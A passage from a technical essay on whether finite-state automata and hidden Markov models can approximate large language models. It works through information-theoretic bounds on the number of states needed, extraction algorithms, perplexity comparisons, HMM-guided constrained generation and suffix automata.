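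In his 2025 paper, Dębowski extends the argument into a chain that leads from Zipf's law to Heaps' law, then to Hilberg's hypothesis, and finally to neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data increase. The step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis again assumes a Santa Fe process, in a more general form. Each token has to refer to some unit of knowledge, and each unit has to contain at least a minimum amount of information that the earlier units don't. The typist's text obeys the first two laws but fails this condition, because its recurring words convey no further information. Dębowski presents the Santa Fe process as an abstraction of how texts convey meaning, not as a literal model of language.

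He also suggests a more modest interpretation, in which the facts are the word forms themselves. Nothing about a person determines that their name is spelled "Okonkwo", so the first mention conveys several bits that later mentions repeat. This makes the assumption more plausible, since every language has arbitrary word forms, and a model that processes names in pieces has to predict their spelling.

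Measurements don't yet give the chain much support. For the simplest Santa Fe process, an exponent of 0.8 in Heaps' law implies that a model's excess error falls as the 0.2 power of the amount of training data and the 0.25 power of the number of parameters. One well-known set of experiments found exponents of about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Dębowski notes that the measured exponents vary widely between studies. His general theorem gives only upper limits on them. These lower values satisfy those limits, but they would also fit many other explanations of neural scaling.

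A trained model is not perigraphic, even if language is. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits of weights, so it can't have learned more than that many incompressible facts. If its context window is bounded, it is also a finite-state process, so the theorem applies to it directly. Dębowski concludes that developers should never stop training their models, because there would always be more facts that a fixed model hasn't learned. An automaton extracted from a fixed model would lack those facts too, but it only has to match the model.

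## Can an approximate automaton get by with few states?

An automaton extracted from a language model may not need to reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, and a small tolerance can reduce an infinite number of states to a handful. A good example is the simple nonunifilar source, which Marzen and Crutchfield analyse in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (2014). It is a hidden Markov model that outputs 0s and 1s and has two hidden states, A and B:

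- In state A, it outputs a 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability.
- In state B, it either outputs a 0 and stays in B or outputs a 1 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

"Nonunifilar" means that the current state and the output do not always determine the next state. Here, a 0 from state A can lead to either state.

A 1 always returns the source to A, so only the 0s since the last 1 affect the prediction. Suppose there have been n of them. The source either moved to B at one of these n 0s or is still in A. Each of these n + 1 possibilities has the same probability, (½)ⁿ, and in n of them the source is now in B. It is therefore in B with probability n/(n + 1). Only B can output a 1, and it does so half the time, so the next symbol is a 1 with probability

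n/(2(n + 1)).

This probability is 0 right after a 1, 0.25 after one 0, 0.33 after two and 0.375 after three. It approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. Since the prediction is different for every number n of 0s since the last 1, an exact deterministic automaton needs infinitely many states. These states are countable because they can be numbered by n, and both Marzen and Crutchfield and *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) describe them as countable. Dębowski writes that the automaton needs uncountably many, but that appears to be a mistake.

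### From infinitely many states to five

Now suppose the automaton's probabilities only have to be within 0.01 of the true ones after every context. It can count the zeros up to 48 and use one last state, with a prediction of 0.5, for all longer runs. The true probability after 49 zeros is 0.49, so the last state is never wrong by more than 0.01, and the automaton has 50 states.

If the last state predicts 0.49 instead, it can cover every run of 24 or more 0s, where the true probabilities range from 0.48 to 0.5. The automaton then needs only 25 states, and no deterministic automaton can achieve this accuracy with fewer. During a long run of 0s, a smaller automaton would have to keep returning to a state it first reached after at most 23 of them. The true probability is at most 0.479 on the first visit but gets arbitrarily close to 0.5 on later ones, so no single prediction can be within 0.01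 of the true probability on every visit.

A requirement on the average error is much easier to meet, because long runs are rare. An automaton with five states can use the first four for runs of zero to three 0s and the fifth for longer runs. The fifth state covers 19% of contexts, and its best prediction is 0.417. Encoding the text with this automaton's probabilities instead of the true ones takes only about 0.0002 extra bits per token on average. This measure of average error is called the KL error.

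The same source therefore needs infinitely many states for exact predictions, 25 for a worst-case error of 0.01, and five for a negligible average error. For this source, the state-explosion objection holds if it is about exactness but fails if it is about feasibility. But the source has only two hidden states, and a long run of 0s changes its predictions very little.

### How the number of states grows as the error shrinks

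In a later paper, *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017), Marzen and Crutchfield study this trade-off for hidden Markov models in general. Someone who knows the model but sees only its output can calculate the probability that it is in each hidden state. These probabilities contain all the information in the past output that helps predict future output. For the two-state source, the probabilities after n 0s are 1/(n + 1) for A and n/(n + 1) for B.

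Each list is a point in a space with one coordinate per hidden state. An exact deterministic automaton needs a state for every point that can keep occurring, and most hidden Markov models have infinitely many such points. To approximate the model, Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space into small cubes and merge the points in each cube into one state. Nearby points give similar predictions for the whole future, so merging them loses little information when the cubes are small.

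The number of occupied cubes depends on how the points are spread out. If they fill a line, halving the width of the cubes doubles the number, and if they fill a surface, it quadruples. The points often form a fractal, whose dimension D need not be a whole number. The number of cubes then grows roughly as

(1/d)ᴰ,

where d is the past-future information lost by merging. This is an upper bound on the number of memory values needed, since a better way of merging may exist.

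For three sources with three hidden states each, they estimated dimensions of about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9. At a dimension of 1.9, making the error ten times smaller multiplies the number of cubes by about 80. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) develops a way to calculate a related dimension from how the points move as the source produces text, without counting cubes.

The two-state source is an easier case, because the approximation error falls exponentially as states are added. Marzen and Crutchfield fitted automata of a suitable form to growing samples of the source's output. Their average number of states grew logarithmically with the amount of data.

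These results are encouraging for sources with few hidden states, but they don't transfer easily to language. The only general limit on D is the number of hidden states, so the bound could be astronomically large for a source with 1,000 of them. The analysis also excludes sources whose past-future information grows without limit, and under Hilberg's hypothesis, text is such a source. The cubes are also not yet the states of an automaton, because two points in the same cube can move to different cubes after the same token.

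### Grouping contexts that are only roughly alike

An extraction algorithm must solve this last problem and also handle the fact that closeness is not transitive. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) presents an algorithm that does both. It was designed for recurrent networks, but it needs only next-token probabilities, so it can run on any language model.

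Their algorithm fills the same kind of table as Carrasco and colleagues' algorithm, with one row per context, but each entry is the probability of the continuation's last token, given everything before it. Using the probability of the whole text would make long texts look alike, since their probabilities are all close to zero. Two rows match if their corresponding entries differ by no more than a tolerance t.

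The two-state source shows why this is not enough to define the states. With t equal to 0.01, the prediction after six 0s matches the one after seven, which matches the one after eight, and so on for all longer runs. But the prediction is 0.429 after six 0s and approaches 0.5 as the run gets longer. A program that merged every matching pair of neighbours would put all these runs in one state, with errors well above the tolerance.

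Weiss and colleagues therefore require two things of each group of contexts:

- Every pair in the group must match, so that a chain of small differences cannot join distant predictions.
- Adding the same token to all the contexts in the group must lead to a single group, so that the automaton is deterministic.

Giving every context its own group always satisfies both requirements, but it leaves as many groups as contexts. The algorithm starts with larger groups and splits them only when necessary. It splits them first to make the transitions deterministic, then to make every pair match. The second round can break determinism, so the algorithm then splits groups again to restore it.

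The runs of 10, 11, 12 and 13 0s start in one group because their predictions all lie within 0.01 of one another. After another 0, the first three runs are still in the group, but the run of 13 becomes a run of 14, which is outside it. The algorithm must therefore give the run of 13 its own group. The run of 12 then leads to a different group from the runs of 10 and 11, so the algorithm must split it off too, and eventually all four are separate. The only group that survives contains every run of 49 or more, because another 0 never takes a run out of it. If the table includes all the shorter runs, the result is the automaton with 50 states.

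A tolerance can therefore save far fewer states than a count of similar predictions suggests. Only about 25 groups of predictions, each 0.01 wide, fit between 0.25 and 0.5, but a deterministic automaton needs about twice that many states.

Carrasco and colleagues use fixed intervals instead, which makes matching transitive. With intervals of 0.01, their definition also gives about 50 states for this source, because runs of different lengths enter the last interval at different times. Weiss and colleagues considered fixed intervals but thought they might separate predictions unnecessarily at the interval edges.

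In practice, their algorithm would probably stop before reaching 50 states. It tests each automaton on a finite number of sampled texts and accepts it if every prediction on them is within the tolerance. A run of 30 or more 0s occurs about once in 140 million tokens, so the test would almost never find an error in such a run. The user can also limit the size of the table, and the algorithm adds the most probable contexts first. These choices are sensible for average accuracy, but they don't guarantee accuracy in every context.

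### A tolerance of 0.01 with a large vocabulary

A per-token tolerance that seems strict for a vocabulary of two tokens can be very loose for one of 50,000. Suppose that after one context the model gives a probability of 0.01 to each of 100 tokens, and after another it does the same for 100 different tokens. No token's probability differs by more than 0.01, so the two distributions match under a tolerance of 0.01, although they have no token in common.

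Recurring names cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, a name's chance of coming next rose from one in a million to one in a hundred after its first appearance. That increase is just under 0.01, so an algorithm with this tolerance could merge contexts that have introduced different characters. It would keep them apart only if the table also had a column that made the name much more likely, such as one that adds "Mr" to the context.

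A smaller tolerance, or one based on the ratio between probabilities, would preserve these distinctions but bring back many of the states the tolerance was meant to remove.

### Short windows predict well on average

The strongest general result in favour of approximation concerns automata that record only the most recent tokens. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that if the past-future information is I bits, the best predictor that uses only the last ℓ tokens has an average KL error of at most

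I/ℓ.

The last I/ε tokens are therefore enough to get the average error down to ε. If the past-future information I is 10 bits and the allowed error ε is 0.1 bits per token, that is 100 tokens. The result holds however far apart the related parts of the text are.

Intuitively, a predictor with a short memory can't keep losing accuracy because it lacks the same information. If knowing the distant past would have improved a prediction, the token that follows reveals something about that past. That token is then in the window, where it can help with later predictions. The proof makes this precise in four steps.

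1. The predictor's error at one position is the information that older tokens give about the next token when the last ℓ tokens are already known.
2. Take a block of ℓ tokens. The information that everything before the block gives about the block is at most I, and it is the sum of the information given about each token in turn, with the earlier tokens of the block known.
3. At every position in the block, the window contains all the earlier tokens of the block and usually some from before it. The predictor's error there is therefore no larger than the corresponding term in the sum.
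4. The errors in the block add up to at most I, so their average is at most I/ℓ.

Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a source that repeats a fixed string of n binary digits forever. Its dependencies never fade, but a window of length proportional to log n is enough to predict it well. If the string has a million random digits, nearly all its 40-digit sequences are different, so the last 40 digits almost always identify the current position.

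### A short window still has too many states

The theorem limits the length of the window, but the number of states grows exponentially with that length. A vocabulary of T tokens gives T^(I/ε) possible windows. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a window of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰. Counting only typical text, at 4 bits per token, reduces the number to about 10¹²⁰.

Windows can also use far more states than are needed to store a small amount of information. The two-state source has at most 1 bit of past-future information, so the theorem guarantees an average error of at most 0.01 bits with a window of 100 symbols. There are about 10³⁰ binary windows of that length, yet the five-state automaton has an error about 50 times smaller than that bound.

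A better choice of states could therefore greatly reduce their number, but it may be difficult to find. Sharan and colleagues prove that, for some hidden Markov models with n states, a predictor restricted to recent tokens needs a window not much shorter than the one their theorem gives. They also prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict certain such models accurately from much less data than the window method needs. These models have only about n² + nT parameters. A source can thus have a compact description even when no efficient algorithm can learn from a reasonable amount of text to predict as well as that description does.

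This hardness result applies to someone who only has samples. Weiss and colleagues mention an earlier method, based on samples alone, that needs about 13 million of them for an automaton with two states and two symbols. An extraction program can avoid this obstacle by also running the model on contexts of its choice, but that doesn't ensure that a small automaton exists.

A small amount of past-future information doesn't guarantee that a few states will be enough either. Sharan and colleagues cite distributions for which the memory needed to capture everything relevant about the past is exponentially larger than the past-future information. We can therefore use the earlier information bound to show that an automaton has too few states, but not that it has enough.

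### What an average can hide

Sharan and colleagues interpret their theorem partly as a criticism of average error. A predictor with no long-range memory can score well on this measure because most tokens don't require any. They write that average error rewards guessing common words such as "a" and "the" too much, and suggest giving more weight to less common words or testing only selected positions.

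Suppose a document of 3,300 tokens gives a ten-digit phone number near the beginning and repeats it near the end, with one token per digit. A model that can look up the number predicts each repeated digit almost perfectly. An automaton whose state doesn't record the number can only pick digits at random, which adds about 3.3 bits of loss per digit, or 33 bits for the whole number. Averaged over the document, the added loss is only 0.01 bits per token. The automaton could match the model perfectly everywhere else and still give the right number only once in ten billion attempts.

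An average error of 0.01 bits could also come from tiny differences spread evenly over all the tokens, which hardly anyone would notice. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Small errors add up

Errors matter in a long text even when they are spread evenly, because the KL error of a whole text is the sum of the errors at its tokens. An error of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens. A typical text generated by the model is then about 1,000 times less likely under the automaton than under the model.

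Whether 10 extra bits matter depends on how the automaton is used. At 4 bits per token, a 1,000-token text takes about 4,000 bits to encode, so 10 more bits would make a compressed file only 0.25% larger. But someone who uses the automaton to verify the model needs to know how often the automaton and the model could produce different texts.

Suppose the model and the automaton each generate a text, with their random choices coordinated so that they agree as often as possible. If they still have a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, they will produce the same 1,000-token text about once in 23,000 attempts. After the first disagreement, their contexts differ, which can lead to further differences.

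Reducing the average disagreement to 1 in 100,000 per token is enough to guarantee that the probability of a forbidden output differs by at most 1% over 1,000 tokens. An automaton with 13 states can do this for the two-state source. A source whose number of states grows as a power of the required accuracy can need many more. With a dimension of 1.9, making the error 1,000 times smaller multiplies the number of cubes by about 500,000.

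This guarantee covers only text that the model generates by itself, so verification against all possible prompts still needs a worst-case bound.

### The trade-off for natural text

To see how much approximation could save for real text, we can combine the information bound with the estimate of Chen and colleagues, roughly 700 shared bits between two parts of a 1,000-token text. An automaton with N states can carry at most log₂ N of those bits from the first part to the second, and its total error on the second part is at least the number of bits it fails to carry. If the second part has 500 tokens and the allowed average error is ε bits per token, the automaton needs at least

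2 to the power of (700 − 500ε)

states. Information theorists call this kind of relationship between memory and error a rate-distortion curve. Because Llama may have memorised some of the texts behind the estimate, the table also shows the result for 100 shared bits.

| Allowed error, in bits per token | Minimum states if the parts share 700 bits | Minimum states if they share 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
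| 0.01 | 10²⁰⁹ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.14 | 10¹⁹⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 1 | 10⁶⁰ | No useful bound |
| 1.34 | 10⁹ | No useful bound |

If the 700-bit estimate is right, allowing an error of 0.1 bits per token reduces the minimum number of states by a factor of 10¹⁵, to 10¹⁹⁶. A billion states become possible only when the error reaches 1.34 bits per token. Knowing the first part improves predictions of the second by only 1.4 bits per token on average, so a billion-state automaton would lose nearly all of that improvement.

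With only 100 shared bits, the answer is less clear. The bound would then allow a billion-state automaton with an error of 0.14 bits per token, which might be good enough for some purposes. But these figures are minimums based on a single division of the text. They leave out what the automaton must remember across other divisions, and it could reach them only by using every state with perfect efficiency.

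The feasibility objection is therefore strong against automata that must closely match a good model's average predictions on long texts, provided the estimate of shared information is roughly right. It is weaker for short texts, where the automaton has less information to carry forward, and when a noticeable loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### Do language models treat different contexts alike?

A person extracting an automaton also hopes the model itself ignores many differences between contexts. Park and Choi propose that it does, at least for particular computations. According to their lifted state hypothesis, a model reuses one internal component for inputs it treats as the same type. This reuse should help the model generalise, but also make it hard to change the model's behaviour on only some of those inputs.

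They tested this prediction by teaching models to label whole numbers up to 1,000. In the first stage, even numbers and multiples of 5 were positive, while multiples of 3 were negative. They left out multiples of 4 and numbers in more than one group, such as 10. In the second stage, they added multiples of 4 with a negative label and repeated examples from the other groups with their original labels. Each stage had 32 training examples.

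The experiment used seven Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. After the first stage, the models generally labelled multiples of 4 as positive, as they would if they had learned a rule for all even numbers. When they learned the exception, their accuracy also fell on the other even numbers, whose label had not changed.

The multiples of 5 served as a comparison because they shared the positive label but were unrelated to the exception. Accuracy on them fell less, and for one model it improved when the researchers retrained all the weights. If the models had simply become more likely to answer "negative", accuracy should have fallen about equally on both groups. Park and Choi found a similar difference when they put up to eight examples of the exception in the context without changing the weights.

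This is reasonable evidence that models process related inputs in a shared way, and such sharing could let a small automaton describe one chosen task. It is much weaker evidence for merging states in an automaton of the whole model. Park and Choi didn't count states or use natural text, and they acknowledge that their behavioural results do not identify the proposed components inside the network. The even numbers could also have similar but distinct internal representations, so that changing the response to one affects the others.

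Two numbers that receive the same label may still need different states. Suppose one text begins with "Remember the number 14" and another with "Remember the number 8". The first rule labels both numbers positive. If each text then introduces the exception for multiples of 4 and asks about the remembered number, the correct labels differ. An automaton that had merged the two contexts because their labels agreed could not label both correctly.

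## How well do finite-state models of natural text perform?

Information theory gives a minimum number of states for a given accuracy, but an actual automaton with that many states may be much less accurate. We therefore have to judge how well automata predict natural text in practice from the ones researchers have built. Some researchers extracted automata from trained networks, some fitted hidden Markov models to text, and others built automata directly from a large collection of text.

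### Automata extracted from text classifiers

Wei and colleagues built automata to imitate two networks that classified natural text, not language models. One was an LSTM that sorted news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy. The other marked comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, with 90% accuracy. The automata's states were clusters of network outputs, 40 for the first task and 20 for the second. The table shows how often successive versions of each automaton gave a test text the same label as the network.

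| Version of the automaton | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rows filled with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Missing rows filled with equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Missing rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Same, with a chance of ignoring each word | 82% | 92% |
| Same, with extra training text | 84% | 94% |

The automaton has a fixed probability of ignoring each word and staying in its current state, which helps it retain information about earlier words. For news titles this probability was 0.4, so the information retained this way shrinks to about 1% after five words. The extra training text consisted of the original sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or by a marker for an unknown word.

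Agreement of 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because about half the comments were toxic, so an automaton that always gave the same label would agree about half the time. The task also requires far fewer distinctions than predicting text. With two labels, the network's output is effectively one number, the probability that the comment is toxic, and the 20 clusters divide the range of that number into 20 parts. GPT-2 outputs a distribution over 50,257 tokens, and an automaton that imitates it must match this distribution after every token, not just give the right label at the end.

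These automata are also hard to read, despite having so few states. The one for news titles has a 40-by-40 matrix for each of 20,317 words, or more than 32 million numbers in total.

The amount of computation is still the obstacle to extracting automata from transformers that predict open-ended text, as with Agarwal and colleagues' conversion method. The closest thing to an automaton extracted from such a transformer is probably a hidden Markov model fitted to text the transformer generated. This approach builds on earlier work that trained hidden Markov models on human text.

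### Hidden Markov models trained on text

Researchers usually compare language models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss in bits per token on text the model has not seen. A perplexity of 64 corresponds to 6 bits per token, and means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens. Halving the perplexity lowers the loss by one bit per token. The comparison is fair only if the models predict the same text with the same vocabulary.

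In a hidden Markov model (HMM) with N states, any state can lead to any other, so updating the probabilities of the hidden states after each token takes about N² multiplications. That is about a billion for 32,768 states. Chiu and Rush (2020), in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, made a model of this size practical with three changes:

- They divided the states into 128 groups of 256 and let each word come from only one group. Once the model has read a word, it has only 256 possible states to consider, which reduces the update to about 65,000 multiplications.
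- A small neural network calculated the transition probabilities from a list of numbers for each state, so that states could share what they learned.
- During training, they switched off a random half of the states in each group at every step, so that the model would not rely on a few favourites.

They tested it on two standard collections. Penn Treebank has 929,000 words of training text and a vocabulary of 10,000, while WikiText-2 has 2 million words and a vocabulary of 33,000. The table gives the perplexity on test text.

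| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of sequences of up to five words | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| Neural network that reads the last four words | 152.0 | 195.0 |
| HMM with 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| LSTM with two layers of 256 units | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| AWD-LSTM, a larger and more carefully trained LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The HMM beat both models that use only the last four words, but AWD-LSTM had about half the HMM's perplexity. The difference is 1.02 bits per word on Penn Treebank and 1.27 on WikiText-2. With a difference of one bit per word, a typical passage of 100 words is about 10³⁰ times less likely under the HMM than under the LSTM. AWD-LSTM dates from 2017 and has only 24 million parameters on Penn Treebank, so the gap between the HMM and a current language model is probably much larger.

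Some of the gap comes from how Chiu and Rush set up their model, not from the number of states. They reset the HMM at the end of every sentence in Penn Treebank and every paragraph in WikiText-2, so it could not use anything before that point. Grouping the states also limits its memory. With 32,768 states, the model can carry at most 15 bits about the preceding text, but the last word already determines the group. The choice among the 256 states in that group leaves at most 8 bits for everything before the last word.

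A deterministic automaton that makes the same predictions could need far more than 32,768 states. For example, the simple nonunifilar source has two hidden states, but its deterministic equivalent needs infinitely many.

Later HMMs handled more text but still performed worse than neural models. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) describes one trained on the One Billion Word dataset, with sequences of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 8,192. It came much closer than earlier HMMs to the performance of diffusion models, but didn't match it. Diffusion models are neural networks that generate text by refining a whole sequence in repeated passes.

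Much smaller HMMs can be readable. *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a 64-state HMM that predicts the *Federalist Papers* one character at a time. Some of its states clearly stand for capital letters and others for digits. A small transformer trained on the same text had a lower perplexity. Sixty-four states can carry at most 6 bits, about enough to record which of the text's 82 distinct characters came last, so such a model can be readable partly because it represents so little.

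### Hidden Markov models distilled from language models

Researchers can distill a language model into an HMM by training the HMM on text the model generates, which reduces the KL divergence between the two. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), Zhang, Dang and colleagues did this with GPT2-large, which they had first adapted to short everyday sentences. They trained an HMM with 4,096 states on sequences of 32 tokens, in 40 rounds with 200,000 new samples each.

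*Norm-Q* (2025) counts 223 million parameters in an HMM of this size for GPT-2's vocabulary. About 206 million of them are in the table of each state's probabilities for the 50,257 tokens. GPT2-large has 774 million parameters.

These HMMs are meant to help the language model, not replace it. Suppose a program has to write a 32-token sentence that contains the phrase "gets cold". Before choosing each token, it needs the probability that the finished sentence will contain the phrase, given each possible choice. Computing this directly from GPT-2 would require adding up the probabilities of as many as 50,257³², or about 10¹⁵⁰, continuations.

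The calculation is short with an HMM. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes a general three-step method called Ctrl-G.

1. Write the requirement as a small deterministic automaton. For "gets cold", it has three states: the phrase has not started, the last word was "gets", or the phrase has appeared.
2. For each combination of HMM state, requirement state and number of tokens left, calculate the probability that the finished text will meet the requirement. The values for one token left give the values for two, and so on. With 32,768 HMM states and 32 tokens, there are about 3.1 million of these numbers.
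3. During generation, multiply the language model's probability for each token by the HMM's estimate that the text will meet the requirement after that token. Then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

The method uses the language model to keep the text fluent and the HMM to look ahead to later tokens. Zhang and colleagues applied it to GPT2-large and to TULU2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. For TULU2-7B, they trained an HMM with 32,768 states on 5 million samples. This HMM has about 2 billion parameters because it stores every transition probability separately.

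Every sentence that Ctrl-G generated with GPT2-large contained all the required keywords. A story-editing test required certain phrases, a certain length or both. Human raters found that 79% of Ctrl-G's insertions met the requirements and were of good quality, compared with 24% of GPT-4's. For story continuations, the figures were 92% and 56%. Raters scored GPT-4's continuations somewhat higher for quality, at an average of 4.40 out of 5 against 4.08, but they often did not meet the requirements.

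This perfect record doesn't show that the HMM closely matches the language model. An HMM with a single state would also guarantee that the text meets the requirement, as long as it gave every token some probability. It would give a token an estimate of zero only if choosing that token made the requirement impossible to meet, and the program would never choose a token with an estimate of zero. A better HMM makes the text more natural, because the program can steer towards the phrase early instead of forcing it in at the end. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that the sentences generated from GPT2-large came closer to human-written ones as their HMM imitated the model more closely.

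*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of how much a distilled HMM misses. The researchers gave an HMM distilled from GPT2-large the context "they fired the coach after just one" and then replaced "coach" with "employee". Words such as "season" and "game" should be more likely after "coach" than after "employee", but the HMM's predictions hardly changed, even though the replaced word was only three tokens back.

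They then built a hybrid that uses the language model's internal vector for the context to set the probabilities of an HMM's hidden states, then predicts the continuation with the HMM. The hybrid's perplexity on continuations was about 10–15% lower than that of ordinary HMMs, for several numbers of states. On the next token alone, it was 60% lower, a reduction of about 1.3 bits.

The hybrid can use the context only through its hidden states. Because the same number of states carries much more useful information in the hybrid than in the ordinary HMM, the HMM must be using its states badly, and a shortage of states is not the only reason for its poor predictions. The hybrid is not a better automaton, however, because it relies on the transformer to read the entire context and choose the state.

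Researchers have since used distilled HMMs for other kinds of guidance. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses one to steer the style and safety of generated text, which, unlike a required phrase, cannot be defined by a simple automaton. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses one to guide a model as it trains on mathematics problems. The researchers deliberately fitted this HMM to the training problems, using about a billion tokens generated from 2,000 of them, and found that this improved control. The HMM did not need to work on ordinary text, which is very different from mathematical reasoning.

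### Automata built from a corpus

The first row of the perplexity table shows a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. This model is an automaton made directly from text, and its state is the last four words. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes n-gram models as a special class of deterministic automata.

With Penn Treebank's vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible states of this kind. The training text has only 929,000 words, so at most 929,000 of these states occur in it, and for the rest the model has to rely on counts for shorter sequences. The model's table grows with the corpus, from about 2 million parameters for Penn Treebank to 5.7 million for WikiText-2, which has about twice as much text.

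We can also drop the four-word limit. To predict the next token, a program then finds the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts which tokens followed it there. Suppose the corpus is just "the cat sat on the mat".

- After "a dog slept on the", the longest ending that occurs in the corpus is "on the". Only "mat" ever followed it, so "mat" gets a probability of 1.
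- After "a bird saw the", the longest such ending is "the". "Cat" followed it once and "mat" once, so each gets a probability of 0.5.
- After "a bird", no ending occurs in the corpus, so the program can use only the overall frequency of each word.

A suffix automaton stores all this by merging phrases that end at the same places in the corpus. For example, "on the", "sat on the" and "cat sat on the" all end only at the fifth word, so they share a state. The corpus contains 20 different phrases, which need only six states, plus one for the case where nothing matches. A corpus of n tokens never needs more than 2n − 1 states, even though the number of different phrases can grow as n². Equivalent strings are merged as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, with two phrases counted as equivalent if they have exactly the same continuations in the corpus.

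Three systems use related ideas. Rusty-DAWG (2024) builds such an automaton for a large corpus so researchers can check how much of a generated text also occurs there. Infini-gram (2024) uses a sorted list of all positions in a corpus, with one entry per token, to find the longest match and count the tokens that followed it. RetoMaton (2022) stores a neural model's vectors for the contexts in a corpus and groups similar ones into states. Each stored context points to the one that came next, and the neural model uses the tokens stored there to improve its predictions. RetoMaton can therefore connect phrases with similar meanings but no words in common, unlike a lookup of exact phrases.

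A phrase lookup gives the exact count of every continuation of every phrase in its corpus, but it can usually match only short stretches of new text. At 4 bits per token, there are about 2⁴⁰, or 10¹², typical phrases of ten tokens. A corpus the size of GPT-3's training data, with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, can contain at most half of them. The longest match for new text is therefore typically about ten tokens long, although quotations and standard phrases can have much longer matches. Extending the typical match by one token would require a corpus 16 times as large.

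The automaton ignores everything in the context before the matched text. It can encode that a certain phrase usually ends in a certain word, but not that the butler in this story is left-handed or which phone number appeared on the first page. An automaton built from 5 × 10¹¹ tokens can have up to about 10¹² states, so its current state can carry at most 40 bits of information about the preceding text.

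It also gives a probability of zero to any token that never followed the matched phrase in the corpus. A single such token in the test text makes the perplexity infinite. Researchers who want a finite perplexity therefore have to combine the counts with those for shorter phrases, as the five-word model does, or with a neural model's predictions.

### What more states have gained

Chiu and Rush trained HMMs of several sizes on Penn Treebank, so we can estimate how much each doubling of the number of states lowers perplexity. The table shows each model's perplexity on validation text.

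| States | Groups | Validation perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | None | 180 | 7.49 |
| 8,192 | 64 | 142 | 7.15 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 134 | 7.07 |
| 32,768 | 128 | 125 | 6.97 |

Each doubling of the number of states saved about a tenth of a bit per word. A doubling adds at most one bit of memory, but the model can store new information in that bit at every word, so small savings add up over a text. Chiu and Rush found that perplexity kept falling up to 65,536 states, though by smaller amounts.

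AWD-LSTM's validation perplexity was 60.0, 1.06 bits per word better than the largest HMM in the table. If each further doubling of the number of states reduced the gap by 0.1 bits per word, an HMM would need between ten and eleven more doublings, or about 50 million states, to match AWD-LSTM. It would probably need many more because the gains are shrinking, and 929,000 words are far too few to learn the behaviour of so many states. The largest HMM already took 433 seconds per pass through the training text, while the smaller LSTM took 23.

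Yang, Liu and Tu (2022), in *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space*, had less success with extra states. As they doubled the number of states three times, from 4,096 to 32,768, their test perplexity fell from 139.1 to 133.4, rose to 137.4 and then fell to 131.1. But they had simplified the calculation by making all transitions pass through 2,048 intermediate values. They note that such a model is roughly equivalent to one with only 2,048 states, so the additional states could not add much memory. At 32,768 states, doubling the number of intermediate values to 4,096 lowered the perplexity by 4.7, to 126.4, compared with a total drop of 8.0 from the three doublings of states.

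Better training has often helped more than additional states. An earlier HMM with 900 states, which Chiu and Rush include for comparison, had a validation perplexity of 284.6. Their own model with 1,024 states reached 180, which is 0.66 fewer bits per word at almost the same size. Increasing the number of states from 1,024 to 32,768 lowered the figure by only another 0.53 bits per word.

They also removed their improvements one at a time from the model with 16,384 states, which had a validation perplexity of 134. Without the network that lets states share parameters, validation perplexity rose to 169. When they trained with all the states switched on, the model overfit. Its training perplexity fell from 115 to 88, but its validation perplexity rose to 157. Each change raised validation perplexity more than halving the number of states would have.

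The number of states can also be a poor guide to accuracy across different kinds of model. On Penn Treebank, the neural network that reads the last four words is formally an automaton with 10¹⁶ states, but it predicts worse than the HMM with 32,768 states. The network's states record exact words, many of which make no difference to what comes next, and contain no information about earlier words.

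These experiments measure how much adding states has improved accuracy under particular training methods. They can't rule out a much better automaton of the same size, since researchers have more than once found better ones with new methods. The argument that no small automaton can come close to a good language model relies on how much information earlier text carries about later text, because this limits the accuracy of any automaton of a given size, however its states are chosen.

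## Do weighted or factored models avoid the explosion?

An automaton with a trillion states can have a short description. Suppose each of the 40 independent yes/no features from earlier has one token that switches it on and another that switches it off. The features have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹², but 40 rules are enough to determine the next state from any of them. The automaton still has as many states as before, but its description grows only in proportion to the number of features. If a short description like this can replace a list of states, the state-explosion objection is much weaker.

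### Searching states without listing them

Model checkers have long relied on this difference. In symbolic model checking, a program represents a set of states by a formula instead of a list. For example, the formula "feature 1 is on" covers half of the 1.1 × 10¹² states. To check that a system never reaches a forbidden state, the program starts with a formula for the initial state and computes a formula for all the states within one step of it. It repeats this until the formula stops changing, then checks whether any forbidden state satisfies the formula.

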